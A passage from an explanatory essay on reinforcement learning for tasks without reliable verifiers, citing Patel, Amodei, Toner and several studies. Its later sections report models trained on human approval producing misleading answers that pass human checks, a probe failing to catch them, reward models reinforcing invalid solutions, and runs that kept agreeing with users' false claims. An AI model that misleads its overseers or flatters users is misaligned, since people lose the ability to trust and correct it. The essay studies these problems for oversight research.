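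His historical account weakens the conclusion a little, since he notes that scientists made progress long before 1838 by judgement that nobody can fully put into words. If people can judge a theory before the final evidence arrives, a grader might learn to do so too. Developers could try training one on old disputes, as forecasting researchers train models on past events. But there are few such disputes, and their outcomes are already in a language model's training data.

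Patel also argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that a task needs to be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that developers can run thousands of attempts in parallel from the same starting point. He thinks this requirement helps explain slow progress in teaching models to operate a computer. A program can easily check whether an order went through, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page. Developers can build copies of websites instead, but they can't copy an election, a court case or the market for a new business.

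The two arguments apply to different tasks.

| Task | Cheap to repeat? | When a reliable verdict arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Competition problem | Yes | At once |
| Forecast of an election | Yes | On election day |
| Winning an election | No | On election day |
| New scientific theory | Cheap to propose, often not to test | Perhaps decades later |
| Poem | Yes | Never, except as readers' opinions |

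A policy can write sixteen poems or sixteen essays about Richard III from the same prompt as easily as it can write sixteen solutions to a mathematics problem. Patel's point about repetition therefore doesn't explain why writing is hard to train. It applies to another group of tasks, which would stay difficult even with a perfect judge.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is more optimistic. In Patel's 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei*, he says that models already generalise substantially from tasks that developers can verify to tasks that they can't. He compares this with early language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other text, while GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to generalise. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise similarly as developers add more kinds of task.

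Amodei is "almost certain", but not completely, that there is a path to tasks without a reliable verifier, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like CRISPR or writing a novel. His company sells these models, and he gives no measurements in the interview. In the controlled experiments on small models, training on checkable problems soon stopped improving conversation. That result fits his view less well, although the experiments covered far fewer kinds of task than he has in mind.

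*On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, mostly agrees with Amodei but expects weaker results outside the tasks used in training. It also argues that more tasks are checkable than people think, if one includes tasks with checkable parts. Helen Toner, who studies AI policy, gives an example in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*. A program can fairly easily check whether a poem obeys formal constraints. Developers could therefore train a model to meet the constraints, but the check wouldn't help choose between two poems that both meet them.

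### When the work outruns the people checking it

Toner asks where else developers can grade hard problems automatically, and how far the gains will spill over into other tasks. If they don't spill over far, models will improve faster at work whose results can be checked than at work that needs judgement. Supervising an AI system needs a lot of judgement. A test suite can show that a new program runs, but someone still has to decide whether it does something the user would not have wanted.

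Wen and colleagues argue that as models take on more complex work, people find it harder to catch subtle errors, and a gap opens between what is correct and what looks correct. Training on human approval can then widen that gap. They warn that people might accept inaccurate scientific findings or biased policies while believing that they are still in control. Their argument doesn't depend on the numbers from their own experiment, which is weak evidence for how often this happens.

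Handing supervision to another model helps only if that model judges well. If models' judgement lags behind their other skills, the supervisor's probably will too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that accepting wrong answers matters most when the verdict becomes a reward, because training then reinforces invalid solutions. Skalse and colleagues advise developers to treat a learned reward as a way of producing a policy, and to validate that policy before deploying it. This is sensible, but on open-ended tasks validation requires the same scarce judgement.

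Examining a model's internals has not yet made up for the lack of a reliable verifier. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. It had detected deliberately planted bad behaviour almost perfectly in earlier work, but it did no better than chance at detecting the misleading answers their training produced.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to use weak supervision instead of replacing it. During training, the researchers give the model a label that indicates how strict its evaluator is. At test time they give it a strict label, in the hope that it will behave as if a careful evaluator were judging it. In one experiment, the rate at which the model agreed with false claims fell from 47.9% to 21.6% on average, and accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. However, only six of the nine runs learned to respond to the label, and the other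 three kept agreeing with the user. The researchers could tell the successful runs from the failures because they had the correct answers.
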